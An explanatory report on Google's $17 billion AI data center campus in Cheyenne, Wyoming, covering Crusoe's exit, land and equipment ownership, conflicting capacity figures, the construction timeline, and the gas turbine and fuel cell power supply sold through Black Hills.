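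Google may also have bought a Crusoe subsidiary. Crusoe said in June that the subsidiary held the local approvals, so buying it would have given Google those approvals and any contracts in the subsidiary's name. The approvals were worth less by November than in January, because the zoning applies to the land regardless of who develops it and Google had already replaced Crusoe's site plan with its own. Crusoe's studies of traffic, drainage and soil could still have saved Google some work.

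A third possibility is that Google paid mainly to remove any claim Crusoe might have had. Google would have wanted to be sure that Crusoe could not dispute its rights before putting billions of dollars into a campus Crusoe had helped to start. This would explain why Google bought out a developer that had been off the project for five months, but there is no direct evidence for it.

Finally, Google could have bought Lots 1 to 3 from Tallgrass in the autumn while settling separately with Crusoe. MATR reported in November that Tallgrass was preparing a one-square-mile site for the project. This might mean that Tallgrass was still in charge of the data center's land, but the report may instead refer to the power plant's lots, which cover 659 acres, just over a square mile.

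Crusoe most likely sold a package of contractual rights, approvals and technical work, and any land most likely came from Tallgrass. A deed or a recorded lease in the name of Jupiter Star Holdings would show whether Google owns the land or rents it.

Google and Tallgrass are also seeking land outside the park. According to Bleizeffer (2026), in *Wyoming delays decision on Google, Tallgrass data center lease*, they have asked the state for exclusive access to 1,700 acres of public land, potentially for 70 years. That is larger than the whole industrial park. As of early December, the state had put off its decision. The request shows that Google is prepared to use leased land for at least part of the project.

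### What others own

Google will own the computing facilities, while other companies own nearly everything that supplies them with electricity. The table shows who owns each part, according to company announcements and regulatory filings from 2026.

| Part of the project | Owner |
|---|---|
| Data center buildings and on-site batteries | Google, through Jupiter Star Holdings |
| Land under the data center | Tallgrass in August 2026; any later change is unconfirmed |
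| Land under the power plant | Tallgrass |
| Gas turbines beside the campus | Tallgrass |
| Fuel cells | AEP, on land leased from Tallgrass |
| New gas-fired units at Cheyenne Prairie Generating Station | Black Hills |
| Rockies Express Pipeline and its 7.2-mile branch to the site | Tallgrass |
| Substation that collects the generators' output | Tallgrass |
| Robinson Substation, which links the site to the grid | Black Hills |
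| Underground storage for carbon dioxide | Tallgrass |

The batteries are the only power equipment on Google's side of the meter, and they store electricity but don't generate it. According to Авдеев, Black Hills plans to add 564 MW of gas-fired capacity at Cheyenne Prairie, an existing power station away from the campus.

Google will still pay for some of what it does not own. In May 2026, state regulators approved the Robinson Substation, which will cost about $20.5 million. The customer is funding it, but Black Hills will own it. MATR reports that Google has also promised to pay for all the power it uses and the infrastructure its growth requires. That promise does not give Google ownership of the equipment.

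Because ownership was divided this way, the November purchase could cover only half of the project Crusoe started. Crusoe helped design the power supply but had no turbines, fuel cells or pipeline to sell.

### What Google plans to build

On the data center lots, Google bought little more than Crusoe's early site preparation and the opportunity to build. Авдеев describes the purchase as a large data center under construction, but Baxtel lists the first building as planned, and groundbreaking had not yet happened when Google made its announcement.

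Google's June plan has four data center buildings instead of the five in Crusoe's plan. The four, labeled DC-1A to DC-4A, total 2.84 million square feet, an average of 710,000 each. Other buildings add about 240,000 square feet, bringing the campus to 3.08 million, compared with 4.0 million in Crusoe's plan. Oladimeji reports that construction should be complete by 2031.

Some reports published after the sale, such as the one by Авдеев, still describe Crusoe's version.

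Google reduced the floor area by 23% but kept the planned load at 1.8 GW, so the smaller buildings do not necessarily mean less computing. Power density would rise about 30%, from about 450 watts per square foot in Crusoe's plan to about 580 in Google's. Google therefore seems to be planning to pack its computers more tightly or waste less space around them.

The buildings will be air-cooled, according to Telecompaper. In a large data center this usually means that fans blow outside air across coils carrying heat from the computers. The alternative is to evaporate water in cooling towers, which uses less electricity but consumes water continuously. Google's site plan allows for an initial fill of water and then "no ongoing water demand for cooling operations", which suggests that a closed loop of liquid will carry heat from the computers to the coils.

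Google has changed the plan for water less than the plan for the buildings. The developers had told the county in January that each building would fill its cooling system once and need very little water afterward. Google's announcement emphasized water more, and Bleizeffer (2026) put the company's promise to "minimize strain on local water resources" directly under the headline of *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming*.

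### What will Related Digital do?

Related Digital is the only one of Google's four named partners without a clear role in supplying power. A Chinese wire report, 财联社's *谷歌将投资170亿美元 在怀俄明州建设其首个数据中心* (2026), states that Google has signed binding agreements with all four. Related Digital therefore appears to have a contract, but the report does not explain what it covers.

Related Digital's other projects suggest what it might do. Its law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026), describes it as a platform for data center development and investment. In Saline Township, Michigan, it formed a joint venture with funds affiliated with Blackstone to develop and finance a $16 billion campus for Oracle. Related Digital and Blackstone both put in equity, and funds managed by the bond investor PIMCO led the lending. The deal closed on 30 April 2026. Blackstone also backs Tallgrass, so Related Digital already had a business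 relationship with one of the investors behind the Wyoming power plant.

The company also has a separate $1.2 billion campus project in Cheyenne, designed for up to 302 MW of computing, of which CoreWeave has leased 88 MW, according to CRN's *Related Digital’s $1.2B Wyoming Data Center Will Be Anchored By CoreWeave*. *Inside The $1.2 Billion Data Center Campus Being Built In Cheyenne* (Jean, 2026) reported that the first building there was close to completion when Governor Mark Gordon toured it in June.

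Related Digital's most likely role is managing the development of Google's buildings, which was Crusoe's job under the original plan. It has recently worked with contractors and officials in the same county, and Google could hire it without giving up ownership. A financing role like the one in Michigan is less likely, because Google told the county that it would own the project and 财联社 reports that Google is supplying the capital. But the site plan predates the November announcement by four months, and Google could have changed the arrangement since.

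### What does the $17 billion cover?

In Google's announcement, Walter describes the data center as "representing a $17 billion investment in the Cowboy State", which leaves unclear whose spending the figure covers. Telecompaper applies the figure to Google's project with its four partners, so it could include their spending. Reuters and 财联社 both treat it as Google's own money.

The $17 billion is probably Google's own spending, without its partners' investments. Tallgrass puts its investment in the power plant at more than $7 billion. In October, AEP announced about $4 billion for the fuel cells, which Век's *Google вложит $17 млрд в дата-центр с энергетической инфраструктурой* (2026) describes as a separate project, and Black Hills plans to spend $1.8 billion on new gas generation. Together that is almost $13 billion. If the $17 billion included all of it, only about $4 billion would remain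 for Google's data center. That is three and a half times the budget of Related Digital's Cheyenne campus for about six times the power. Some of the partners' figures may overlap, but even if Tallgrass's $7 billion included the fuel cells, Google's share would be only about $8 billion.

Google has not said in which years it will spend the $17 billion. *Google 斥資 170 億美元興建懷俄明數據中心 鞏固 AI 基礎設施佈局* (方, 2026) calls it a long-term investment, and MATR notes that there is no timeline for completing the full buildout. By contrast, the day before the Wyoming announcement, Google promised $15 billion for data centers in Malaysia over 2027 and 2028, according to Baxtel. The Wyoming buildings alone should take until 2031, so the spending will probably take at least five years.

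The sum may also include Google's promised support for local education and workers. Merzbach (2026) reported in *Community perks for $17B Google data centers in Wyoming seen as ‘vague’* that the company was still working out the specifics. Such programs usually cost a tiny fraction of what a data center does, so they would make little difference to the total.

#### Why not $50 billion?

The earlier figure of more than $50 billion most likely covered the whole campus, including more than $40 billion for the data center, so Google's $17 billion should be compared with the $40 billion. Per gigawatt of planned load, Crusoe's data center would have cost about $22 billion and Google's about $9 billion.

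The smaller campus cannot explain a gap that large, because Google cut the floor area by less than a quarter, while its figure is less than half of Crusoe's. It is also unlikely that Google found a way to build the same thing for so much less, even if it did have concerns about Crusoe's costs.

The most plausible explanation is that the two figures cover different things. AI chips and the servers that hold them are usually the largest expense in an AI data center, and a company can quote the center's cost with or without them. If Crusoe's $40 billion included the computers and Google's $17 billion covers mainly buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, both figures could be reasonable. Google also designs many of its own AI chips, so it may pay less for them than Crusoe would have paid an outside supplier. Google may instead have counted only the spending it has approved so far, and may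 announce more as later buildings go ahead.

If the $17 billion is Google's alone, adding its partners' announced spending brings the project's total to about $30 billion, less any overlap between Tallgrass and AEP. That total is still well below $50 billion, but it is more comparable than Google's $17 billion because the $30 billion and $50 billion figures both include the power supply.

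## How large is the campus, and when will it run?

The campus should draw 1.8 GW at full size, which it is due to reach around 2030. Press reports have also given its size as 2.7 GW, 702 MW and 10 GW. All four figures come from the companies involved, but they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Who has used it | How others misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 GW | Planned load of the data center | Crusoe, Tallgrass, Black Hills | As constant use all year |
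| 2.7 GW | Generating capacity for the project | Tallgrass in January 2026, Black Hills in October | As the size of the data center |
| 702 MW | AEP's fuel cell plant | Google's partners in November 2026 | As the size of the data center |
| 10 GW | Possible size after later expansion | Crusoe and Tallgrass | As part of the approved plan |

### Where the confusion began

The 2.7 GW figure became public at the county hearing in January 2026, when Tallgrass's Raymon Williams said gas turbines and fuel cells would supply up to that amount of power. Jean took this to mean the data center had grown by 50% since its announcement. Inside Climate News also covered the county's vote but still described a 1.8 GW data center, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *Wyoming County Approves What Could Become the Largest Data Center in US*.

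The utility's statements support the second reading. Black Hills Corp. (2026) told investors in its first-quarter results that it had reserved generating equipment to help serve a "1.8 GW data center project", and it used the same figure in June. Enerdata reports that in October the company described 2.7 GW as the total resource portfolio for Google. In July Oladimeji still made the mistake of contrasting Crusoe's 1.8 GW campus with Google's 2.7 GW campus, as if the project had grown when it changed hands.

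The 900 MW difference is a generous margin, equal to half the load. Part of it is the reserve that Black Hills' large-load rates require. But the January and October totals may not cover the same plants, because Williams was describing generators beside the campus and Black Hills has since announced its own gas units at another site.

In November, MATR mistook the 702 MW capacity of AEP's fuel cells for the size of an "initial facility", which could suggest a first phase of the campus. The fuel cells are only part of the power supply and could cover about 39% of the campus's full load.

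### Has Google confirmed 1.8 GW?

The 1.8 GW figure comes from Crusoe, Tallgrass and Black Hills, and there is only indirect evidence that Google kept it. measuredai notes that the utility was still describing a 1.8 GW project in August, after Google had changed the building plans. The October portfolio of 2.7 GW is also consistent with that load. Google's own announcement gave a dollar figure for the project, $17 billion, rather than a capacity, so a final load somewhat above or below 1.8 GW would not contradict any known promise by Google.

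The evidence for 10 GW is much weaker. Crusoe and Tallgrass described it as a possibility in July 2025, and AP's *Cheyenne to host massive AI data center* reported that the campus could grow to as much as five times its initial size. Crusoe no longer has a role, but Авдеев repeated the figure in November 2026 when reporting the sale, describing it as part of the original 2025 plan. Google's site plan covers four buildings, and the county has approved nothing close to 10 GW.

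Land would be one obstacle. The industrial park has 1,375 acres for a 1.8 GW data center and its power plant. At the same density, 10 GW would need about 7,600 acres. Tallgrass has bought several sections around the park, and the two companies' request for 1,700 acres of state land suggests they want room to expand. The new Robinson Substation has ten line terminals, six of them reserved for future use, according to measuredai. These facts are consistent with an expansion, but the spare terminals could also serve other customers, and none of them commits Google to one.

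### How much electricity will it use?

In theory, the campus could use up to 15,800 gigawatt-hours, or 15.8 terawatt-hours (TWh), of electricity a year. That assumes it constantly draws 1.8 GW, the peak consumption reported by TechRadar, citing Bloomberg. Actual use will be lower because some computers are always idle, under repair or waiting for replacement, and cooling needs fall in winter.

Engineers express the difference as a load factor, the average load divided by the peak. A large AI campus might have a load factor of about 80%, since its computers run day and night, but this is an assumption because Google has no operating record in Wyoming. The campus would use 12.6 TWh a year at 80%, or 9.5 TWh at a more cautious 60%.

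The table compares these amounts with Wyoming's annual electricity sales, which are roughly 17 TWh according to the US Energy Information Administration, and with the electricity the world's data centers used in 2024, which the International Energy Agency estimated at about 415 TWh.

| Load factor | Annual use | Compared with Wyoming's consumption | Compared with the world's data centers in 2024 |
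|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8 TWh | 93% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 12.6 TWh | 74% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 9.5 TWh | 56% | 2.3% |

The campus's share of world data center electricity use will be smaller by the time it is complete. The International Energy Agency expects the total to more than double between 2024 and 2030, which would put the campus at a little over 1%.

Local reports have exaggerated the campus's power use relative to Wyoming's. Jean wrote that 1.8 GW was almost twice the entire state's power use and 2.7 GW almost three times. Those ratios imply that Wyoming uses a little under 1 GW on average, but the state uses 17 TWh a year, which averages about 1.9 GW. The campus would therefore use somewhat less than the whole state does now. Comparing 2.7 GW with the state's consumption is also wrong because much of that capacity will be on standby at any given time.

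The campus would use more electricity than all the homes in Wyoming combined, as AP reported. At 750,000 American homes per gigawatt, 1.8 GW would supply about 1.35 million homes, and Wyoming has roughly 250,000 households.

#### The local utility

At full load, the campus will draw 4.1 times Cheyenne Light's record peak of 439 MW. If the four data center buildings share the load equally, each will draw about 450 MW, more than the utility has ever delivered to all its customers at once.

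Demand on the utility was already growing quickly. In May, Black Hills Corp. reported a record load of 393 MW, 4% above the 2025 peak, and by July the record had risen another 46 MW. measuredai found that the peak has grown about 41% over three years, mainly because of other data centers. Microsoft and Meta together have about 600 MW under agreement there. Google's campus is three times as large as the two combined.

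### How many AI chips could it run?

A 1.8 GW load could run roughly a million of today's AI chips, depending on the type of chip and how much power goes to other equipment.

If Google filled the campus with Ironwood, one of its own AI chips, introduced in 2025, it could run about 1.3 million of them. Google has said that a full cluster of 9,216 Ironwood chips draws nearly 10 MW, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including the network that links them. The estimate assumes that cooling and electrical losses take 10% of the campus's load, and that storage and ordinary servers take 10% of what remains, leaving about 1.46 GW for AI computing. If cooling and losses took 20%, which is possible because air cooling uses more electricity than evaporating water, the campus could run about 1.2 million chips.

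Crusoe would probably have installed Nvidia chips, which it rents out through its cloud service. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including the rack's other processors and switches. Under the first set of assumptions, the campus could run about 875,000 of these chips. Fewer chips would not necessarily provide less computing power, because Nvidia and Google chips do different amounts of work.

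Both totals assume that every chip runs at full power and that the whole campus is used for AI. Google may use part of it for search, video or ordinary cloud customers. It will also be buying chips in 2028 and later, and each of those is likely to draw more power and do much more computing than an Ironwood chip. The campus could then hold half as many chips and still have several times the estimated computing power.

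### How does it compare with other campuses?

measuredai ranks Tembo among the largest planned AI campuses in the United States. At 1.8 GW, however, it would not be the largest. SEJ's summary reserves that title for the 10 GW version.

Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, is the closest comparison because Crusoe also started Project Jade. The Abilene campus has a planned load of 2.1 GW, including the extension for Microsoft. If its first eight buildings are all the same size, the two that were operating in June 2026 can draw about 300 MW, a seventh of the planned total.

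Amazon plans about 2.2 GW for its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where it opened the first buildings in 2025 to run models for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Meta has announced more than 2 GW by 2030 for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which could grow to 5 GW. Crusoe and Tallgrass suggested 10 GW for Cheyenne, twice Meta's upper figure.

On operating capacity, Tembo is well behind Abilene and New Carlisle. It has no data center buildings yet, so its operating capacity is zero.

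### When will the campus open?

In June 2026, Black Hills Corp. expected to begin service in early 2028. According to measuredai, its management had expected in February to begin about a year earlier, in the first quarter of 2027. The company said in its June statement that the project "continues to progress as planned" and did not mention the earlier date.

The delay to the data center itself is shorter, at a few months from the first building's planned opening. Crusoe's January plan was to open that building by the end of 2027, so a utility connection in early 2027 would have powered little besides construction work and equipment tests. Crusoe's exit may explain some of the delay, but Black Hills has not given a reason.

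Enerdata reports that Google's demand under the October contracts will grow between 2027 and 2030, so some demand would come before the early 2028 date Black Hills gave in June. Black Hills may have moved its date forward again, but more likely the 2027 demand is small. Building construction is not due to start until 2027, and a 700,000-square-foot building usually takes more than a year to complete. The 2027 demand could come from temporary power for construction and the testing of the first equipment.

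The power plant will probably not be finished by early 2028 either. Tallgrass expects its own construction workforce to peak at 2,740 people around then, measuredai reports, and a project is usually months or years from completion when its workforce peaks. The first computers may have to run on temporary turbines, which Tallgrass included in its plans partly for this purpose. If those turbines or their permits are late, a finished data center building could stand idle.

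The completion date is less precise. Google's electricity demand should reach its full level in 2030, but Laramie County's planning director expects construction to continue until 2031. Both dates could be right if the last work is on offices or other support buildings, or if Google finishes fitting out a building after its power supply is ready. The right to use the site's temporary construction well expires at the end of 2030, which suggests the developers expected most of the heavy work to be over by then.

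#### Has construction started?

Work on the energy supply has started. Tallgrass began building the gas pipeline to the site on 2 March 2026, and by July its crews were laying out and boring pipe. Work on the Robinson Substation began on 10 June, the same day Black Hills denied that the project had paused. Major parts for the power plant's two largest turbines were due to start arriving in July.

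The data center has been slower. In January, Power Magazine reported that officials said construction would begin soon. On 6 November, MATR reported that groundbreaking was still "expected soon" and gave no date. As of early December, there was still no public report of a groundbreaking.

This order of work makes sense because some power equipment takes years to obtain, but it leaves Google little time. To open even one building in early 2028, Google would have to go from bare ground to working computers in about 15 months, including at least one Wyoming winter. It could do that if it starts soon and opens the first building in parts. If construction doesn't begin until mid-2027, the first building is more likely to open in late 2028 or in 2029, even if Black Hills is ready to supply power sooner.

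## How will the electricity be generated?

Natural gas will provide almost all of the campus's electricity. Tallgrass and AEP plan to generate most of this gas power next to the data center with two large turbines, three fuel cell yards and several dozen smaller turbines. Black Hills plans more gas-fired units at Cheyenne Prairie. The two large turbines and the fuel cells could produce about 1.86 GW, slightly more than the planned load of 1.8 GW. Most of the remaining equipment is for the first years of operation and for backup.

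The most detailed figures come from Tallgrass's state air permit and its July 2026 filing with federal regulators, both of which measuredai analyzed in August. The plan could still change, since Tallgrass said in the federal filing that its choice of generators was "not yet final".

### The gas supply

The gas will come from the Rockies Express Pipeline, a 1,700-mile interstate line that starts in Rio Blanco County in northwestern Colorado and crosses the southeast corner of Wyoming. The pipeline serves eight states, from Colorado to Ohio, according to an order by the federal energy regulator, FERC (2019). A power plant of this size needs more gas than the small pipes that serve homes and shops can carry, so Tallgrass is building a branch line, or lateral, from the interstate pipeline. The lateral is 7.2 miles long and 36 inches in diameter, and ends at a meter station in the southeast corner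 of the power plant's land.

The campus may burn gas from outside Wyoming. The Rockies Express meets other pipelines at the Cheyenne Hub, which is in Weld County, Colorado. The FERC order concerns a 70-mile pipeline that brings gas to this hub from processing plants in Colorado. Gas from different fields mixes in the pipeline, so the campus may increase demand for Wyoming gas, as the county commissioners hoped, while using a good deal of gas from elsewhere.

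The lateral can carry 419,000 dekatherms of gas a day. A dekatherm is a million British thermal units, roughly the heat from burning 1,000 cubic feet of gas. If the large turbines and fuel cells need about 6.5 dekatherms per megawatt-hour, running them at full power all day would take about 290,000 dekatherms, or 69% of the lateral's capacity. The smaller turbines are less efficient and might need 10 dekatherms per megawatt-hour. Running all the turbines in the current permit alongside the fuel cells would take about 540,000 dekatherms a day, more than the lateral can deliver, so Tallgrass evidently does not expect to run everything at once for long.

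A single lateral is also a weak point. If it failed, the turbines and fuel cells would lose their gas at the same time, and the backup turbines would be useless unless they had another fuel stored on site.

### Fuel cells

AEP's plant will use solid-oxide fuel cells made by Bloom Energy. Each cell is a thin ceramic plate with an electrode on either side. Air flows past one electrode and fuel past the other, at several hundred degrees Celsius. The cell produces electricity in four steps:

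1. Heat and steam convert the natural gas, which is mostly methane, into hydrogen and carbon monoxide.
2. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons at the first electrode and becomes electrically charged.
3. The charged oxygen passes through the ceramic, which blocks electrons, and reacts with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide on the other side. This reaction releases the electrons and forms water vapor and carbon dioxide.
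4. The electrons flow back to the air side through an outside circuit, and this flow is the electric current.

A single cell produces only about a volt, so Bloom stacks many of them in a cabinet it calls an Energy Server. Each server delivers roughly 300 kilowatts, so the Cheyenne plant will need more than 2,000 of them. The cells produce direct current, which inverters convert to the alternating current that power lines carry.

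Bloom builds the cabinets in a factory, so AEP can install them in batches and start some before the rest arrive. If one cabinet fails, the site loses only a tiny part of its supply. The cells use no water in normal operation, and they work best at constant output, which suits computers that run day and night. But the cells slowly lose output with use, and the owner has to replace them every few years. They also take a long time to heat up from cold, so they make poor standby generators.

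AEP probably chose fuel cells mainly for speed. Large gas turbines are in short supply, but AEP is better placed than most buyers. It said in July that it had secured about 13 GW of them for deployment through 2031 (Patel, 2026, *AEP Plans $4 Billion Fuel Cell Power Plant for Google*). It still signed a deal for up to 1.6 GW of generators from another company, Mainspring, in the same week that it announced the fuel cell plant. AEP therefore seems to want equipment that it can install before many of its turbines arrive. The fuel cells must also be ready by the end of 2028 to qualify for a federal tax credit.

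#### From 900 MW to 702 MW

The announced size of the fuel cell plant has changed several times, partly because companies were describing different things.

| Date | Size | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Up to 900 MW | Maximum in the state permit application |
| January 2026 | Up to 1,000 MW | AEP's first order from Bloom plus its option to buy more |
| July 2026 | About 650 MW | Cells that AEP planned to connect at Cheyenne |
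| October 2026 | 702 MW | The plant that AEP announced |

The permit allowed up to 900 MW. Cleanview reported that AEP had first agreed to buy 100 MW of fuel cells, with an option on another 900 MW, and that it exercised the option in January. Most of the cells are a newer model, the Energy Server 6.5, and 72 MW are the older Energy Server 5.

It is less clear why the plant's reported capacity rose from about 650 MW to 702 MW. AEP may have added cabinets, or the smaller figure may exclude electricity that the plant itself uses. The higher figure is the better guide because it is more recent. *AEP to invest $4bn in 702MW fuel cell project for Google* (Mishra, 2026) reported it in October. AEP seems to have bought more fuel cells than it needs at Cheyenne, but it can use the rest elsewhere because the cabinets are easy to move.

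### The two large turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot, expanding mixture through rows of blades, which turn a generator. A simple-cycle unit releases its exhaust at several hundred degrees Celsius. A combined-cycle unit uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives another turbine. The best combined-cycle plants turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with about 35% to 40% for a typical simple-cycle unit.

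Tallgrass will install two M501JAC turbines in a combined-cycle configuration. The manufacturer, Mitsubishi Power, announced in May 2026 that the pair would provide about 1,150 MW of "site-ready" power. The air permit lists 580 MW per unit, or 1,160 MW in total. The turbines' combined nominal rating is 1,330 MW.

The difference is mainly due to altitude. Manufacturers rate turbines in standard conditions, at sea level and 15°C. Cheyenne is about 6,200 feet above sea level, where air pressure is roughly 20% lower. A turbine draws in about the same volume of air wherever it is, so in thin air it takes in less oxygen and can burn less gas. The permit allows for a loss of 12.7%:

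1.33 GW × (1 − 0.127) = 1.16 GW

A loss of 12.7% is small for that altitude. Cold air is denser, which partly makes up for the lower pressure. If output falls in proportion to air density, the permit's figure would match a temperature of about −11°C, so Tallgrass may have used a winter rating. That would make sense in an air permit because a turbine burns the most fuel in cold weather. Alternatively, the plant may have extra burners to produce more steam.

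If 1.16 GW is a winter rating, the two units might produce only about 1 GW on a 30°C afternoon. They and the fuel cells together would then fall slightly short of 1.8 GW when the data center needed the most cooling.

Large combined-cycle units are a natural choice for a customer that needs power all year, because they use less fuel than smaller turbines. They also take longer to build and start, and a fault in one of these two would remove 580 MW at once. Tallgrass apparently secured the turbines before it said where they would go, since the May announcement was about the "delivery location" of the first two. Mitsubishi Power called them Phase 1 of the Cheyenne Power Hub, which suggests Tallgrass hopes to add more.

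### Smaller turbines for early supply and backup

Tallgrass also plans dozens of simple-cycle turbines, many of them aeroderivative, meaning derived from jet engines. Aeroderivative turbines are small and usually start within minutes, and some come on trailers. A developer can put them into service long before a combined-cycle plant is ready.

The permit Wyoming issued on 2 July 2026 allows 40 of these smaller turbines. Twenty-four are temporary and will power the first computers while Tallgrass finishes the large units. They will also help start those units, because a combined-cycle plant needs electricity to run its pumps and turn its turbines before it can generate any.

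The other 16 are permanent. measuredai describes them as both regular generation and backup for the combined-cycle plant, so they may run more often than units used only for backup. They would be most useful on hot days and when one of the large units is out of service.

#### The permit and the proposed amendment

On 21 July, less than three weeks after receiving the permit, Tallgrass asked the state to amend it. The two large turbines would stay, but Tallgrass would replace all the smaller ones.

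| | Permit of 2 July | Amendment filed 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbines | 2 | 2 |
| Smaller turbines | 40 | 54 |
| Total turbines | 42 | 56 |
| Makers of the smaller turbines | Mainly GE Vernova | Baker Hughes (30) and Mitsubishi (24) |
| Nominal capacity of all turbines | 2.76 GW | 2.58 GW |
| Capacity at the site | 2.20 GW | 1.83 GW |

The amended fleet would have more machines but less capacity because the new machines are smaller. The average nominal size of the simple-cycle turbines would fall from about 36 MW to 23 MW.

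But the site capacity in the amendment looks too low. Subtracting the two large turbines leaves 54 smaller ones with a nominal capacity of 1.25 GW but an output of only 0.67 GW at Cheyenne, a loss of 46%. The same calculation for the July permit gives a loss of 27%. Altitude affects both fleets, so it cannot explain such a large difference. The amendment's site capacity may exclude the large turbines' steam stage, which normally provides about a third of a combined-cycle plant's output. In that case the smaller turbines would lose about 15%, which is more plausible, and the amended fleet would be almost as powerful as the permitted one. Tallgrass is therefore probably giving up much less than the 0.37 GW that the site figures imply.

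measuredai links the amendment to Google's decision to build four data center buildings instead of five. This is not very convincing, because Google's smaller campus has the same planned load. A problem with delivery dates or prices is more likely, since Tallgrass is replacing one manufacturer's machines throughout the smaller fleet.

The amendment was still pending when measuredai published its analysis in August. Until the state approves the amendment, Tallgrass may build only what the July permit allows.

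### Black Hills' own gas units

The new gas-fired capacity in Black Hills' $1.8 billion plan is apparently the 564 MW that Авдеев reported at Cheyenne Prairie. The station opened in 2014 with 132 MW, so the addition would be more than four times its original capacity.

These units are almost certainly separate from Tallgrass's turbines. They have a different owner and site, and Black Hills began reserving its own equipment in the spring, using the customer's cash advance. Mitsubishi's two large turbines went to Tallgrass.

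In August, Linn Evans told investors that the equipment Black Hills had reserved would not cover the full 1.8 GW. The new units would supply 564 MW, about 31% of the load.

Black Hills may have taken over some of the backup that Tallgrass originally planned to provide. Black Hills announced its units less than three months after Tallgrass proposed a smaller fleet. That would be a change in who supplies the backup, and would not mean that any turbines had been counted twice.

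### Does the capacity add up?

The companies have announced more than enough capacity to supply the campus. The table adds up the site capacity of the turbines, the fuel cells and Black Hills' units.

| Equipment | With the July permit | With the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Two large combined-cycle turbines | 1,160 MW | 1,160 MW |
| Smaller turbines | 1,040 MW | 670 MW |
| Fuel cells | 702 MW | 702 MW |
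| Black Hills' units at Cheyenne Prairie | 564 MW | 564 MW |
| **Total** | **3,466 MW** | **3,096 MW** |
| Amount above the 1.8 GW load | 1,666 MW | 1,296 MW |
| Amount above the 2.7 GW portfolio | 766 MW | 396 MW |

Both totals are larger than the 2.7 GW resource portfolio that Black Hills described in October. The temporary turbines probably explain most of the difference, because a utility would not normally rely on them for a contract that runs until 2048. If the 40 smaller turbines in the July permit are all about the same size, the 16 permanent ones could produce about 420 MW. The permanent equipment would then total about 2.85 GW. The remaining difference of about 0.15 GW could come from lower summer ratings or changes to the fleet since July.

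Tallgrass's 2.7 GW in January came from a different mix of equipment, which Cleanview put at 900 MW of fuel cells and about 1.8 GW of turbines. The total has stayed the same either largely by coincidence or because the companies were aiming for a fixed amount of reserve.

Black Hills' rules for very large customers require capacity equal to at least 115% of the customer's actual peak load, or 2.07 GW for a load of 1.8 GW. This capacity can come from more than one kind of plant. In a briefing for state legislators, Black Hills Energy (2024) listed several options, including generators built for a single customer, renewable power with batteries, and purchased power backed by physical plants.

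Google's portfolio is well above that minimum, largely in case one of its two large turbines stops. The remaining permanent equipment could then still produce about 2.27 GW, enough for the whole campus. If both stopped, it could produce about 1.69 GW, slightly too little, and Google would have to reduce its computing, buy power from the grid or use any temporary turbines still on the site.

The supply will be tighter in the early years, before all of this equipment is running.

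### From the generators to the computers

All the power from the generators beside the campus will go to Tallgrass's substation on the northern edge of the plant. A substation connects power lines, protects them from faults and uses transformers to change the voltage. Lines 1,000 to 2,000 feet long will carry the electricity there at 230 kilovolts (kV), a voltage that utilities often use for long-distance transmission. At a higher voltage, a line needs less current to carry the same power, so it loses less energy as heat.

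About twenty lines will carry the power 1.5 miles from the substation to the data center at 34.5 kV. If they share the full load equally, each will carry about 90 MW. Transformers at the data center will lower the voltage further, because servers cannot use electricity at 34.5 kV.

Two other 230 kV lines, each about half a mile long, will connect Tallgrass's substation to Black Hills' Robinson Substation, which links the campus to the grid. Robinson is a switching station, so it connects lines at the same voltage and has no transformers to step the power down.

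#### The 600 MW limit

Tallgrass's federal filing limits the power that can flow from its site onto the utility's transmission system to 600 MW. Google can still draw 1.8 GW because the data center's power travels over the dedicated 34.5 kV lines and never enters the wider network.

The local system could not absorb the plant's full output, since even 600 MW is well above the utility's record peak of 439 MW. If the data center disconnected at full load, it would leave a surplus of about 1.8 GW. Tallgrass would have to reduce the plant's output within seconds, and the limit stops it from sending the whole surplus to the grid.

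The 564 MW from Black Hills' new units at Cheyenne Prairie will flow from the grid to the campus, so Google needs the link at Robinson to use any of it.

#### Why connect to the grid at all?

Mitsubishi Power says one reason for the connection is that it would let the project use renewable energy in the future. Wind and solar farms need far more land than the campus has, so most of their power would have to arrive over transmission lines. None of the capacity announced for Google so far is wind or solar, although Cleanview says solar could be added in a later phase.

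Reliability is a more immediate reason. During AI training, thousands of chips can start and stop work together, so the load may change by many megawatts within seconds. A power plant that serves only one customer has to match every change by itself, or the frequency of its current will drift from the 60 cycles per second that American equipment needs. On a large grid, hundreds of generators share the adjustment. Google's batteries could also help because they can respond in a fraction of a second, before a backup turbine can start.

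The connection also gives Black Hills more ways to supply the campus. Kerri Schlachter, who manages the utility's policy on western power markets, describes supplying large customers with a mix of power bought on the market and power from contracted and utility-owned plants. In *Large Loads & Reliability*, Schlachter (2026) adds that these customers' backup generators might help the wider grid in an emergency. At Cheyenne, the surplus capacity could be useful to other customers when the campus does not need it.

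Google generally prefers grid connections. Corio, its head of data center energy, has said that the company considers power plants beside its data centers only where regulators allow them and while it works toward connecting both to the grid.

The grid cannot replace the power plant, though. A fault in one large turbine would remove more power than Cheyenne Light's record peak demand, and the batteries, other generators or neighboring utilities would have to replace it almost immediately. If the gas lateral failed and stopped every generator on the site, Black Hills could send the 564 MW from its new units and whatever power it could buy elsewhere. Google would probably have to shut down more than half of the campus unless it had enough emergency generators of its own.

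## Who sells the power, and who pays?

Black Hills will sell Google the campus's electricity and will buy most of it from Tallgrass and AEP next door. Google has promised to cover the full cost, and Wyoming's rules for very large customers are meant to have the same effect. Most of the known contracts are consistent with that promise. The main risk to other customers is that Google could use much less power than planned, or stop buying it years before the plants' costs are recovered.

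### Private supply or utility power?

Tallgrass has described the power plant in two ways. Its air permit application calls the plant "behind-the-meter", which normally means that a customer gets power from a generator on its site instead of buying it from the utility. Crusoe gave the county commissioners the same impression. But in July 2026 Cheyenne Power Hub told the federal energy regulator, FERC, that all the output from the turbines and fuel cells would be sold to Black Hills, which would supply the data center "through a retail sale". This arrangement covers all three phases of the project, according to measuredai.

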